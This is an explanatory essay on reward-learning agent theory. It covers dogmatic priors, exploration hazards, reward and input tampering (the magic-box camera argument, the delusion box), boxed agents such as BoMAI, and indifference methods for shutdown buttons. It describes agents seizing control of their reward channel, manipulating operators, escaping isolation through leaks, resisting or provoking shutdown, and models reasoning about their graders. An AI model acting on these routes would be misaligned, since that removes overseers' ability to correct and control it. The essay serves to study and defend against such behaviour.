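The change to the prior is also small by the usual measure. When ε is 0.01, Leike and Hutter's construction amounts to choosing a programming language in which the original environments take seven more bits to describe. They consider such languages unnatural but found no satisfactory way to define a natural one. Requiring the language to have a short translation into some reference language raises the same problem of how to choose the reference language.

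### Why obedience produces no evidence

As long as the agent obeys, an environment and its twin give every observation the same probability, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly one. The robot's odds on hell therefore stay at 99 to 1 even after a million cans. Fudenberg and Lanzani's most durable false models persist for the same reason.

The dogmatic prior distorts the robot's other beliefs less than the extreme prior that made it distrust an accurate camera. The robot can still learn exactly how the camera works and how many cans the office produces, and its errors are confined to beliefs about actions it doesn't take. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value while it follows that policy.

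The robot can't correct those errors by watching people either. If a technician moves the camera a hundred times in front of the robot and nothing bad happens, the twins will have predicted that as well as the originals did, because the twins predict punishment only for the robot's own departures.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis that accompanied a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, tested a simpler dogmatic prior in a small simulated maze. The agent started in a corner and assigned a high probability, though less than 1, to the adjacent squares being traps. In a trap it would lose 5 points per step forever, while waiting would lose it 1 point per step. There were no traps, but the agent sat in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive rewards.

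A belief short of certainty would have been enough to keep the agent there. The best squares in these mazes gave about 75 points per step. Suppose the agent was sure that the next square was either a trap or one of these. Moving would be worth −5p + 75(1 − p) per step, where p is the probability of a trap, and this is worse than the −1 for staying whenever p is above 0.95. If the agent expected a smaller reward from a safe square, a lower probability would be enough.

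### When disobedience becomes worthwhile

A dogmatic agent will still depart from its policy if it expects too little reward from obeying. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the robot expects an average reward of 0.30 from collecting cans. Under its original prior, it would expect 0.90 from holding a can up to the lens all day. Its dogmatic prior reduces this to 0.01 × 0.90, or 0.009, so it keeps collecting cans. It would switch to holding up the can only if the reward it expected from collecting fell below 0.009.

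In the summer the office empties, and the expected reward from collecting falls to 0.02. The robot still obeys, although under its original prior it would expect 45 times more reward at the camera. If the office then closes for good and the expected reward from collecting falls to 0.005, the robot goes to the camera, because the 0.009 it expects there is now higher. Leike and Hutter say that an agent in this position does not have much to lose.

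If the robot then receives even one positive reward, all the twins are refuted, because they predicted a reward of zero with certainty. The odds of 99 to 1 in favour of hell drop to zero, and the robot is left with its original prior, under which standing at the lens was always the best plan. If the office reopens, the robot will not go back to collecting cans. A dogmatic belief lasts only until the agent's first departure goes unpunished, whereas a belief with a prior of one would have survived. Even an accidental departure, such as the arm brushing the lens, can end the dogmatic belief if the robot's world model counts the accident as its own action.

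A dogmatic belief also depends on the agent considering permanent disasters possible. Leike and Hutter note an exception for agents whose hypotheses include only environments where every state can be reached from every other, provided that these agents plan further ahead as time passes. No disaster is permanent in such environments, so a sufficiently patient agent will find it worth the risk to test the belief. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes such environments, but an office where a robot can fall down the stairs and break does not meet this assumption.

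### Agents that treat their own actions as evidence

AIXI treats itself as outside the environment it predicts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that assign probabilities to whole universes, themselves included. These agents therefore have to predict their own actions as well as their observations.

Dogmatic beliefs remain possible in this setting and may be harder to escape. AIXI has to believe that touching the camera would cause something terrible, but an embedded agent need only believe that touching it would be evidence of something bad. It might think, for example, that robots which touch their cameras mostly exist in universes where rewards are low. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a self-fulfilling trap, because the agent avoids the action and so never collects the data that would correct the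 belief.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that, in any environment with several agents, each agent can be assigned any deterministic policy, meaning one that never chooses at random, and there will be beliefs that make every agent's policy the best response to what it believes. Nothing that any of the agents observes contradicts those beliefs. A team of robots could therefore settle into a pointless routine, with each robot certain about everything it sees and wrong about all the alternatives. The researchers conclude that learning rationally, from a prior that gives the truth some weight, does not guarantee good behaviour.

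Planning only a few steps ahead does not solve the problem. Some proposed agents plan a fixed number of steps and rely on a learned prediction of their own behaviour after that. Catt and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that, for any reasonable set of hypotheses, such agents would eventually act as well as their beliefs allow. Meulemans and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample that uses dogmatic beliefs and again relies on a specially chosen programming language.

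### Acting on one hypothesis at a time

One remedy is to make the agent act for a while as if a single hypothesis were true. This is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933 for much simpler problems. The agent draws one environment at random from its posterior, so an environment with a probability of 1% comes up in 1% of draws. It follows the best policy for that environment for long enough to cover most of the future it cares about. Then it updates its posterior on what it has seen and draws again.

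Each of the dogmatic robot's draws has about a 1% chance of producing an environment without hell. Suppose that touching the camera is the best plan in all of these environments. The robot then has less than a 1% chance of obeying through 459 draws in a row. When it draws an environment without hell, it goes to the camera, receives a positive reward and stops expecting hell. An ordinary Bayesian agent never goes to the camera, because it averages over all its hypotheses before it acts, and the twins dominate that average.

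*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected shortfall of an agent using Thompson sampling shrinks to zero over time in every environment that the agent's prior gives some weight. The shortfall is the difference between the most that any policy could achieve from the agent's present position and what the agent's own policy achieves.

The words "from the agent's present position" greatly weaken the guarantee. If the robot has fallen down the stairs and can no longer move, all policies are equally good, so its behavior counts as optimal. A stronger guarantee would compare the agent with one that had acted well from the start. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves such a guarantee, that the total shortfall grows more slowly than time, but only for environments in which the agent can recover from its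 mistakes.

Thompson sampling can also be slow. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared it with an ordinary Bayesian agent in mazes where one hidden tile gave rewards. All the agents started with uniform priors, so there was no dogma to overcome, and the Thompson sampler did worse. It would pick a tile where the reward might be, walk there and wait, while the Bayesian agent kept moving and checked many tiles on the way. If the tile it picked was more than six steps away, farther than it could plan ahead, it did nothing useful. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per move, since planning for one hypothesis takes less computation than planning for all of them.

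### What thorough exploration leads to

A more serious objection is that some beliefs about disaster are true. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied agents with the strongest form of this guarantee, under which the agent's value V approaches the optimal value V\* with probability one in every computable environment. They assume that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning no course of action that brings near-maximal reward forever. Under that assumption, every event is certain either to happen or to eventually become inaccessible to the agent.

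If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually loses any recognisable chance of doing so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. Almost any capable agent in the real world has the means to destroy itself, and they observe that mental hospitals treat even a pen as such a means. An agent that has lost every such means has also lost most of its other abilities.

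The proof uses the dogmatic twin in reverse. Suppose the robot has stuck its arm into the lift machinery four times, gained nothing and stopped. Imagine a world that matches the real one until the fifth attempt, after which the robot gets the maximum reward forever. A program could simulate this world, and it is consistent with everything the robot has seen. An agent that is guaranteed to do well in every computable world must do well in this one, so it has to try a fifth time. The same argument applies to every later attempt, and to any single action or sequence of actions. If each attempt carries a 1% risk of destruction, the robot has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them.

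Thompson sampling has a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over time. Cohen and colleagues prove a weaker result for agents with this kind of guarantee: either the event happens, or opportunities for it become so rare that their long-run frequency falls to zero. They add that the same results apply to the existing agents of both kinds even if the environment contains a heaven.

These theorems describe what happens in unlimited time and don't specify when the disaster will occur. They also apply only to an agent that rules nothing out. An agent that gave zero probability to any reward from the lift machinery would not have to keep trying it, so an extreme prior is one way to avoid the result. A Bayesian agent like AIXI avoids it by giving up the guarantee. One of the paper's authors did the same as a child. He wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never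 tried it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

Cohen and colleagues show with a small example that a Bayesian agent can stop exploring even if its prior is not dogmatic. One button always gives a reward of 1/2. A second button gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that it never switches. If it does switch, an early time is more likely than a late one. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous step's. Trying the second button at the start is then worth at least 0.5875, so the agent should try it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the button will never switch rises to 102/103. One more try would then be worth at most 0.455, which is less than the certain 0.5. The agent therefore stops trying, and if the button switches at step 200, it will never find out. Cohen and colleagues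 consider this reasonable, given the alternative.

Meulemans and colleagues list the problem as open: nobody has found a method of exploring that reliably overcomes dogmatic beliefs and is also safe.

### Being dogmatic on purpose

Leike and Hutter presented the dogmatic prior as a flaw in AIXI, but a designer could also use it as a tool, by choosing a safe policy and making the agent expect disaster if it deviates. The agent would then be as safe as the policy, but no better at its job. Leike and Hutter prove that with a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's expected reward comes within any chosen margin of the policy's in every environment. A designer who already has a complete, safe and useful policy could run that policy instead of AIXI.

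Dogma would be more useful if it covered only part of the agent's behaviour. Suppose the twins punish touching the camera and nothing else. By the same arithmetic, touching the camera is worth at most ε, so the robot avoids it as long as some permitted plan is worth more. The robot can still look for better ways to collect cans. But the designer again has to list the forbidden actions, and the dogma won't deter the robot from trying any route the list omits, such as asking the technician to hold up a can.

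Copying a trusted person's policy avoids some dangers that a list of prohibitions would miss. Cohen and colleagues argue that a human mentor may avoid very dangerous sequences of actions simply because they are complicated and unfamiliar, even if the mentor couldn't recognise the danger. An agent that does only what the mentor would do avoids them too. Their own agent, Mentee, instead leaves all exploration to the mentor and otherwise acts on its own beliefs. It asks for help more often when it expects to learn more, and in the long run it stops asking and performs at least as well as the mentor. In a simple test environment where some mistakes were irreversible, it did better than both a weak mentor and agents that explore for themselves. Mentee still needs a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster in question, such as a pilot for flying or a surgeon for surgery. Another attempt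 to get caution without copying a fixed policy is the pessimistic agent, which judges each plan by the worst outcome it takes seriously.

The designers must also keep obedience worth more than ε, or the robot will go to the camera when the office closes and lose its fear for good. In principle this is easy, because the designers control the reward. If ε is 0.01, they could give the robot a reward of 0.02 at every step in which it obeys, whether or not there are any cans. Once it had learned to expect this reward, it would have no reason to take the risk.

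## Fixing what the agent believes about its reward channel

The dogmatic robot leaves its camera alone because it expects to suffer if it touches the camera. Designers could instead make it certain that only cans in the bin earn reward, and that nothing it does to its reward channel makes any difference. Rewards reach the robot through this channel, which runs through the lens, the wiring and the program that turns a picture into a number.

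### The box and the camera

Cohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that experience gives an agent little support for that certainty. Their main example, retold in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The box is hypothetical, and they assume it so that nobody can blame the outcome on a badly chosen measure of success.

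A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number in the camera's picture. These numbers have always matched, so both hypotheses fit the agent's records perfectly.

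The agent can test the two hypotheses with a sheet of paper. While the box displays 0.4, the agent writes a 1 on the paper and holds it in front of the lens. The box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.4, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The program reads whatever number is in the picture, so the agent receives 1 and can discard the box hypothesis.

The agent's best plan is now to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. People would switch off an agent that did this openly, so the plan must include stopping them. Even an agent that is almost sure of success can improve its odds, for instance by cutting the risk of failure from one in a million to one in ten million. More energy always provides a little more protection against asteroids, cosmic rays and people. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would leave no energy for people to live on.

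The conclusion rests on six assumptions, which Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a podcast interview:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so will pay for information that is worth the price.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
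4. Testing the hypotheses costs it little.
5. Its possible actions are rich enough that some sequence of them would let it take over the world and secure the camera.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win.

A built-in belief would violate the third assumption. Cohen thinks some agents already have the necessary bias. To a chess program, "I get reward when I win at chess" is a far simpler hypothesis than "I am on planet Earth, where a computer is simulating a game of chess and rewards me when it registers a win". The program would not make even one move to test the second hypothesis. But an agent that has to understand computers and cameras to do its job can represent the camera hypothesis with little added complexity.

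A strong bias may not be enough if the agent plans far ahead. Suppose it gives the camera hypothesis one chance in a million, it loses one unit of reward by testing the hypothesis, and controlling the camera would earn it an extra 0.5 per step. Testing is then worthwhile if the agent cares about more than two million future steps, which is a little over two days at ten steps a second. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards would not run the test, but it would also break the fourth assumption, because even a quick test uses up much of the time it cares about.

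### Whether agents think about where reward comes from

Some researchers, including Alex Turner, doubt that trained agents pursue reward. Training uses reward to select among policies, but the selected policy need not contain any concept of reward. Cohen's interviewer compared this to breeding from the best dog in each litter, where the dogs get better at the task without learning that anyone is choosing between them.

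Cohen replied that this may hold for narrow tasks but not for an agent that must work out new tasks as it meets them. An agent that moves between unfamiliar video games, for example, must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do. A physical process delivers that observation, and the agent may be able to interfere with the process.

The evidence from trained systems is mixed. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level, so it behaved correctly only when the coin was there. It had apparently learned a habit that coincided with reward, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it had a theory of where reward came from. Cohen considers such agents limited, arguing that a more rational one would consider both explanations and switch as soon as acting on the favoured one stopped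 earning reward.

Language models look more like the agents in his argument. Højmark and colleagues cite studies from 2026 in which training checkpoints of several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader wanted, without special prompting. In their own experiment, an o3 checkpoint kept or broke its promises depending on what it had learned about its grader, which suggests that such beliefs can also steer behaviour. These findings support the first assumption but bear much less on the fifth and sixth, since a model that tries to please its grader hasn't taken control of the grader.

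### How sure an agent must be

An agent may suspect that it can control its own inputs and still not find it worthwhile to try. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, worked out a bound on how much suspicion is needed. They imagined a delusion box, meaning any mechanism that lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. If the surroundings produce the observation oᵉ, the agent receives

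o = d(oᵉ),

where d is a program of the agent's choosing. At first, d passes everything on unchanged. An agent like AIXI, whose observations include its reward, can write a d that replaces the reward with 1 and leaves the rest of its view intact.

Let P be the agent's probability that it has a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if it does. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time

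P > 1 / (2 − r̄).

For a can-collecting robot that averages 0.30, this is about 59%. If the robot would average 0.30 whether or not the box existed, 30% would be enough.

An agent that is certain it can manipulate its reward channel expects less reward from doing its task honestly. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) proves this for any agent with one action that always yields the maximum reward of 1, when no task action averages more than some lower figure, r_task. Starting with a task action instead reduces the agent's expected reward by at least 1 − r_task. The lemma assumes that the maximum-reward action exists and that the agent can find it, which are the facts a designer would want to hide.

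Ring and Orseau also considered agents that don't maximise reward. An agent that seeks to observe a goal being achieved would use the delusion box to fake the observation, and one that seeks to predict its inputs would use it to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using the box, because output it programmed itself can't teach it anything about the outside world. That agent's beliefs about the box can be accurate, but with a reward-maximising agent the designers have to keep P below the threshold, and setting P to zero looks like the surest way.

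### Giving the camera hypothesis probability zero

In the magic box example, the designers could set the probability of the camera hypothesis to zero. If the agent then holds up the paper, perhaps by accident, while the box displays 0.4, it receives a reward of 1. Because the agent is certain that its reward equals the number on the box, it has to conclude that the box has changed to 1. If it sees the box only through the camera, it will even see a 1 there.

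The agent still has to explain why the display changed. It might start out thinking there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that raising a paper marked 1 makes the box display 1, and otherwise attribute such jumps to a random fault that occurs once in a thousand readings. If it raises the paper once and the box displays 1, the two explanations are about equally likely. If this happens a second time, the odds are a thousand to one that the paper caused it. Because the agent's fixed belief is that the box measures how good the world is, it concludes that holding up a sheet of paper is the best thing it can do for the world.

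So the agent will hold up the paper just as readily as if it believed the camera hypothesis. The designers removed the explanation that the reward follows the camera, but the planner only uses predictions of how much reward follows each action, and the explanation that the paper changes the box predicts the same reward. The disguised model of the basement survived in the same way.

A second camera, pointed at the side of the box, would read 0.4 while the reward is 1. The agent can conclude that this camera is faulty, as the robot with two thermometers did about the accurate one, and still expect a reward of 1 for holding up the paper.

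To remove that expectation, the designers would have to exclude every hypothesis in which the paper affects the reward by any route. The agent would then distrust its accurate rewards too, like the can-collecting robot that could blame only glitches. A ban on paper also wouldn't cover a photograph, a mirror or a magnet near the wiring. The designers can't ban every route from the agent's actions to its reward, because the agent is supposed to raise the number by improving the world. They would need to know which routes are legitimate, but they wanted the box because they couldn't list the ways of making the world better.

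In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen considers a milder version of the idea. During training, people could put paper in front of the camera themselves and press a button to signal that the resulting reward does not count. The camera hypothesis would then have to become "the reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button", which takes longer to write down, while the box hypothesis would stay as simple as before. Enough such tricks might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it. Cohen has not shown that this works, and said he would like others to find out whether it is reasonable.

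### Which arrow to remove

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to mark the illegitimate routes. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. An arrow from X to Y means that X can affect Y. An agent can have a reason to change X for the sake of reward only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its decisions through X to a reward. A missing arrow can therefore rule out a motive for tampering, but a complete chain shows only that there might be one.

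Reward-function tampering means changing Θ_t, the reward function in force at time t, in a way the designers did not intend. The can-collecting robot would do this if it rewrote the program that counts cans. The causal chain runs from an action to Θ_t to the reward. Input tampering means corrupting the program's input without changing the program. The robot would do this if it taped a photograph of a can over the lens, and the agent with the paper does it too. Here the chain runs from an action to how the observation depends on the world, then to the observation, then to the reward.

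Everitt and colleagues analyse several remedies. The table gives the link that each one cuts and the main conditions it needs.

| Remedy | Link it cuts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, future changes considered | Later reward functions → the rewards that count | A private, uninformative and state-based reward function |
| Current reward function, future changes ignored | The same, and later reward functions → later actions | A private and state-based reward function |
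| Direct learning | Actions → the reward function | Private, uninformative user data that do not enter the reward, and a correct account of how users give feedback |
| Counterfactual reward function | Actual actions → the reward function that counts | The conditions in the first row, and user behaviour that the agent can learn to predict |
| History-based reward | None: the function withholds reward from tamperers | A fixed policy that reliably does the task |
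| Belief-based reward | Raw observations → the reward, except through the agent's beliefs | A private world model, readable beliefs and observations that sometimes reveal progress |

A reward function or world model is "private" if it affects the world only through the agent's actions. It is not private if other people can inspect it, because the agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. An "uninformative" reward function gives the agent no information about how the world will develop. If users' reactions to tampering would reveal such information, the agent may tamper just to observe them. Reward is "state-based" if it depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function will be in force later.

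The first four remedies address reward-function tampering, and a small simulated world shows how they differ. The agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain tiles lets the agent flip the signs of the rewards itself. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds worth +1 and collects them all.

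Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent judges the future by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing by flipping the signs. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 2007 for agents that can rewrite their own code. But if the agent foresees that its later actions will follow whatever function it has then, it can still gain by controlling that function, so it avoids the user, keeps its mistaken function and gathers rocks.

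The other version plans as if its present function would govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to avoid the user or to seek the user out. In the simulated world it passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds. Its planning assumption is false, because its later actions will follow the corrected function. Koen Holtman's input-terminal agent also plans on a false assumption. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, may naturally ignore future changes to the function, while some variants of SARSA, another such algorithm, may take them into account. They favour neither version in general, since an agent that guards its function also protects it from accidents.

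Direct learning removes the editable reward function. The agent instead treats the user's corrections as evidence about an intended reward function that it never sees. It goes to the user as soon as possible, provided it trusts what the user says. It gains nothing by corrupting evidence it needs, but it may seek more evidence than the user wishes to give. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might interrogate the user by force.

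An agent with a counterfactual reward function estimates how the user would have corrected it if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. It then maximises the resulting reward function regardless of what it has actually done, so it gains nothing by manipulating the user. But it may ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

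### Rewards that depend on what the agent believes

None of these methods stops the agent from putting paper in front of its camera, because the paper changes the input, not the reward function. A history-based reward function, which takes everything the agent has done and observed as input, could in principle prevent this by giving reward only while the agent follows one approved policy. But as with the dogmatic prior, designers who had such a policy could simply run it.

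Bill Hibbard's more useful proposal, from 2012, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the raw observation. In another version of the simulated world, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over its view. It has already seen where the real diamonds are, and it has to keep track of them to predict what it will see if it clears its view later. A reward function based on these beliefs can count the real diamonds and ignore the pictures.

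This remedy depends on the agent knowing that its camera can be fooled. If the magic-box agent knows that it is holding paper in front of the lens, it believes that the box still displays 0.4, and a belief-based reward is 0.4. If designers hard-code the belief that the camera always shows the box correctly, the same agent will believe that the box displays 1, and its reward will be 1. The hard-coded belief would therefore restore the motive to fool the camera, which Hibbard's method had removed.

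Belief-based rewards can also lead an agent to protect its beliefs from change. The same numbers might mean "90% likely to be a diamond" in one world model and "10% likely" in another. If the world model changes but the reward function does not, the agent may seek the opposite of what it sought before. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist changes to its world model, including improvements. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no such reason if it plans as though it will keep using its current world model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the world model is private.

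Sometimes the reward channel runs through a person, as when a system recommends articles and earns reward from readers' likes. Such a system can gain by changing what readers want. Ward, Everitt and colleagues compare two responses. An impact measure penalises the system for changing readers' preferences, but this gives it an incentive to keep them from developing new interests. A path-specific objective calculates reward using the preferences readers would have had after some standard recommendation, so the system gains nothing by changing their preferences or keeping them fixed. The system may still change preferences by accident, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the method does nothing about echo chambers.

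Everitt and colleagues claim that, under reasonable assumptions, a suitable combination of these methods would remove the agent's motive for both kinds of tampering. They leave open how to choose a good reward function. The diagrams reflect the designers' assumptions about the world, and an agent that learns its own world model may end up with different arrows.

### A room in which the belief is true

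Another approach is to change the agent's surroundings so that the desired belief is true. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes an agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads the text it displays, types replies and gives it rewards. It works in episodes of limited length and tries to maximize only the current episode's rewards. No information can leave the room while the door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and its remaining rewards are all zero.

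An ordinary agent could gain by persuading the operator to leave the room and seize control of its reward channel. BoMAI could not gain this way, because all its rewards for the episode would be settled before the operator got outside. It therefore has no use for power in the outside world, which is why its designers call it unambitious.

BoMAI still has to learn this, and the ambiguity between box and camera returns in a new form. The operator gives a reward, and the computer stores it in a memory cell. BoMAI might suppose that the reward given is what counts, or that the reward stored is. Both hypotheses fit its experience as long as nobody has tampered with the cell. Under the second hypothesis, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that later changed the cell. Cohen and colleagues conclude that good properties in a causal diagram do not guarantee good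 behaviour.

Their remedy is a prior that favours world models which need little memory during an episode. Each model is a program with a limited memory tape, which it can use at any time, and an unlimited one, which it can use only between episodes, when it can't output rewards. A model that treats the outside world as frozen during an episode can leave all its calculations about that world until the episode ends. A model in which outside events change the current episode's reward has to do the calculations for those events on the limited tape.

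The prior weight of a model is proportional to

β^Space,

multiplied by a factor that depends on the size of the program, where β lies between 0 and 1 and Space measures the memory available during an episode. If the tampering model needs 20 more cells than its rival, a β of 1/2 makes it about a million times less likely on this count, and a β of 1/10 makes it 10²⁰ times less likely. In an earlier version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, counted only the length of the tape. The later one also counts the program's internal states, since doubling their number has the same effect as adding a cell.

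This prior gives every model a nonzero probability. BoMAI plans with the single model that is most probable at the start of each episode, so the prior only has to keep the tampering model from being the most probable.

Cohen and colleagues call a world model benign if it meets two conditions. First, its predicted rewards match some feature of the real world, with the same probabilities under every possible sequence of actions. Second, that feature's value during an episode does not depend on anything outside the room that the agent's actions in that episode have affected. The reward the operator gives meets the second condition, but the number in the memory cell does not if it reflects events the operator has set in motion outside.

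Theorem 5 states that as β approaches zero, the probability approaches one that BoMAI's most probable model is benign in every episode after some point. The proof combines the agent's accuracy with its limited memory. With probability one, BoMAI's model eventually predicts the results of the agent's actual behaviour as accurately as required. A small enough β makes it very likely that, after some point, this model never needs more space than a perfectly accurate one. The theorem assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign does need more space, in which case BoMAI can't keep choosing one.

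The argument depends mostly on the space assumption. It seems plausible, because modelling a room and the world beyond it should take more memory than modelling the room alone. To test the general idea, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the neural networks that performed above the median and picked the one whose widest layer was narrowest. The widths ranged from 8 to 1,600 units and tended to grow with the number of variables describing the task. This is weak support, since the tasks were unrelated and programmers chose the widths. Even two walking tasks with the same number of variables, 24, had widths of 400 and 1,600. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and suggest comparing tasks where one contains all of the other.

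The theorem also does not cover the early episodes. It does not specify how small β must be or when the last dangerous model will drop out, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. BoMAI would need to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it, so nobody can build it as described.

Like the agent Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is separate from the operator. It eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, if the truth is among its hypotheses. A convincing but wrong answer may still earn a high reward. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this fault by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its proposal.

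### Making the agent believe it, or making it so

BoMAI's designers want it to believe that certain interference will not raise its reward, which is much like the belief that went wrong with the magic box. But the walls and the locked door make BoMAI's belief true. No experiment with the outside world can raise its reward before the episode ends, so it does not have to explain away an experiment like the one with the paper. Better information should therefore make the belief more secure. Cohen and colleagues argued in 2019 that BoMAI would keep to its task even if it became omniscient, whereas an omniscient magic-box agent would know about the camera.

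The room protects only against plans that need the outside world. BoMAI can still gain by flattering or misleading the operator, who might carry a bad idea out of the room. It also has a reason to talk the operator out of leaving early, because opening the door ends its reward. Partly for this reason, the time limit has to hold. Cohen gives the example of an agent that cares about the next hour but could break the clock in an hour and a half. If the episode lasts until the clock signals its end, and the signal never comes, the agent's hour may not end when the designers expect.

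Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating the reward process will work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. BoMAI answers part of this objection, because it has less to gain from escaping than an agent that cares about rewards in the distant future. But it must have no way to reach outside and get something back before the episode ends. If a badly sealed cable let it contact an accomplice who could change the memory cell in time, BoMAI might learn this from experience, and its accurate beliefs would then give it a reason to use the cable. An agent that assigned leaks zero probability would ignore the cable, unless it found a permitted explanation that predicted the same rewards.

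## Acting as if an event were impossible while knowing that it is not

An agent that ignores a leaking cable because it gives leaks zero probability will also mispredict everything the leak affects. Designers can get the same behavior from an agent with accurate beliefs by changing its rewards. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* calls this effective disbelief. The agent behaves as if some event Z could never happen, while still giving Z its true probability. To achieve this, designers give the agent the same fixed reward in every world where Z happens. Its actions then cannot change its reward in those worlds, so it chooses them entirely for the worlds where Z does not happen.

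### Why certainty and indifference lead to the same choices

Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, R(h) the reward for that history, and μ(h | π) the probability of h if the agent follows policy π. Let q be the probability of Z, and suppose that q is less than 1 and does not depend on the policy.

An agent that is certain Z will not happen strikes out all the histories that contain Z and scales up the rest, so that their probabilities again add up to one. It values a policy at

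V_certain(π) = Σ R(h) μ(h | π) / (1 − q),

with the sum running over the histories without Z. An indifferent agent keeps every history at its true probability, but receives a constant c whenever Z happens. It values the same policy at

V_indifferent(π) = qc + Σ R(h) μ(h | π) = qc + (1 − q) V_certain(π),

where the sum again covers only the histories without Z. The term qc adds the same amount to every policy, and 1 − q multiplies every policy's value by the same positive number. Neither changes which policy comes out best, so the two agents choose alike. This is the paper's Theorem 13.

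The agent certain of tails and the indifferent agent would both bet on tails at any odds, but they value the bet differently. Suppose the coin is fair, and the bet pays $1 on tails and costs $1,000 on heads. An ordinary agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000, or −$499.50, and declines. The agent certain of tails values it at $1 and accepts. The indifferent agent gives heads a probability of 0.5, but its reward after heads is a constant 0 whether or not it bets. It therefore values the bet at $0.50 and declining at $0, and accepts. If the constant were $7, betting would be worth $4 and declining $3.50, so it would still accept. It would accept even if the coin landed heads 999 times in 1,000, because betting would be worth a tenth of a cent more to it than declining.

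### Events the agent can influence

The proof requires q to be the same whatever the agent does. *'Indifference' methods* calls an event unriggable if, after any history, its probability does not depend on the agent's policy. The toss of a coin that the agent cannot reach is unriggable, but the agent can change the probability that a button within its reach is pressed.

If the agent can change q, qc is no longer fixed, so the agent's choices can depend on c. Suppose the agent in the coin bet can bend the coin for free. With a constant of 0, making the coin always land tails raises the value of the bet from 0.50 to 1, so the agent bends it towards tails. With a constant of 7, making it always land heads raises the value from 4 to 7, so the agent bends it towards heads. An agent certain of tails would have no reason to bend the coin.

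Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove the corresponding result for an agent that has a shutdown button and gets a constant utility for shutting down. If the constant is too low, the agent will accept some loss in its work to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will accept a loss to get the button pressed. An agent that cannot press the button itself might do harm on purpose so that its programmers will press it.

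### The concert robot

*'Indifference' methods* illustrates effective disbelief with a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. Half the customers are adults. The robot can see whether a customer looks old enough, and appearances are right two times in three. At the door, it gives the customer a wristband, refuses one or asks for identification. Identification always shows whether the customer is an adult, but the robot loses 1 point for asking. A person then checks a random 1% of customers, corrects any wrong wristband decision and deducts 1 point from the robot for it. Later, the robot works at the bar, where it earns 1 point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to somebody without one.

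The designers want the robot to judge ages at the door and obey the wristbands at the bar. But the robot can foresee that every wristband will bring it a point later. If it gives wristbands only to customers who look old enough, half of all customers get one and the expected fine per customer is 1/3 × 1/100, so the robot expects 149/300 of a point per customer. If it gives everyone a wristband, it makes a mistake with half its customers but is fined for only one mistake in 100, so it expects 99/100 of a point per customer.

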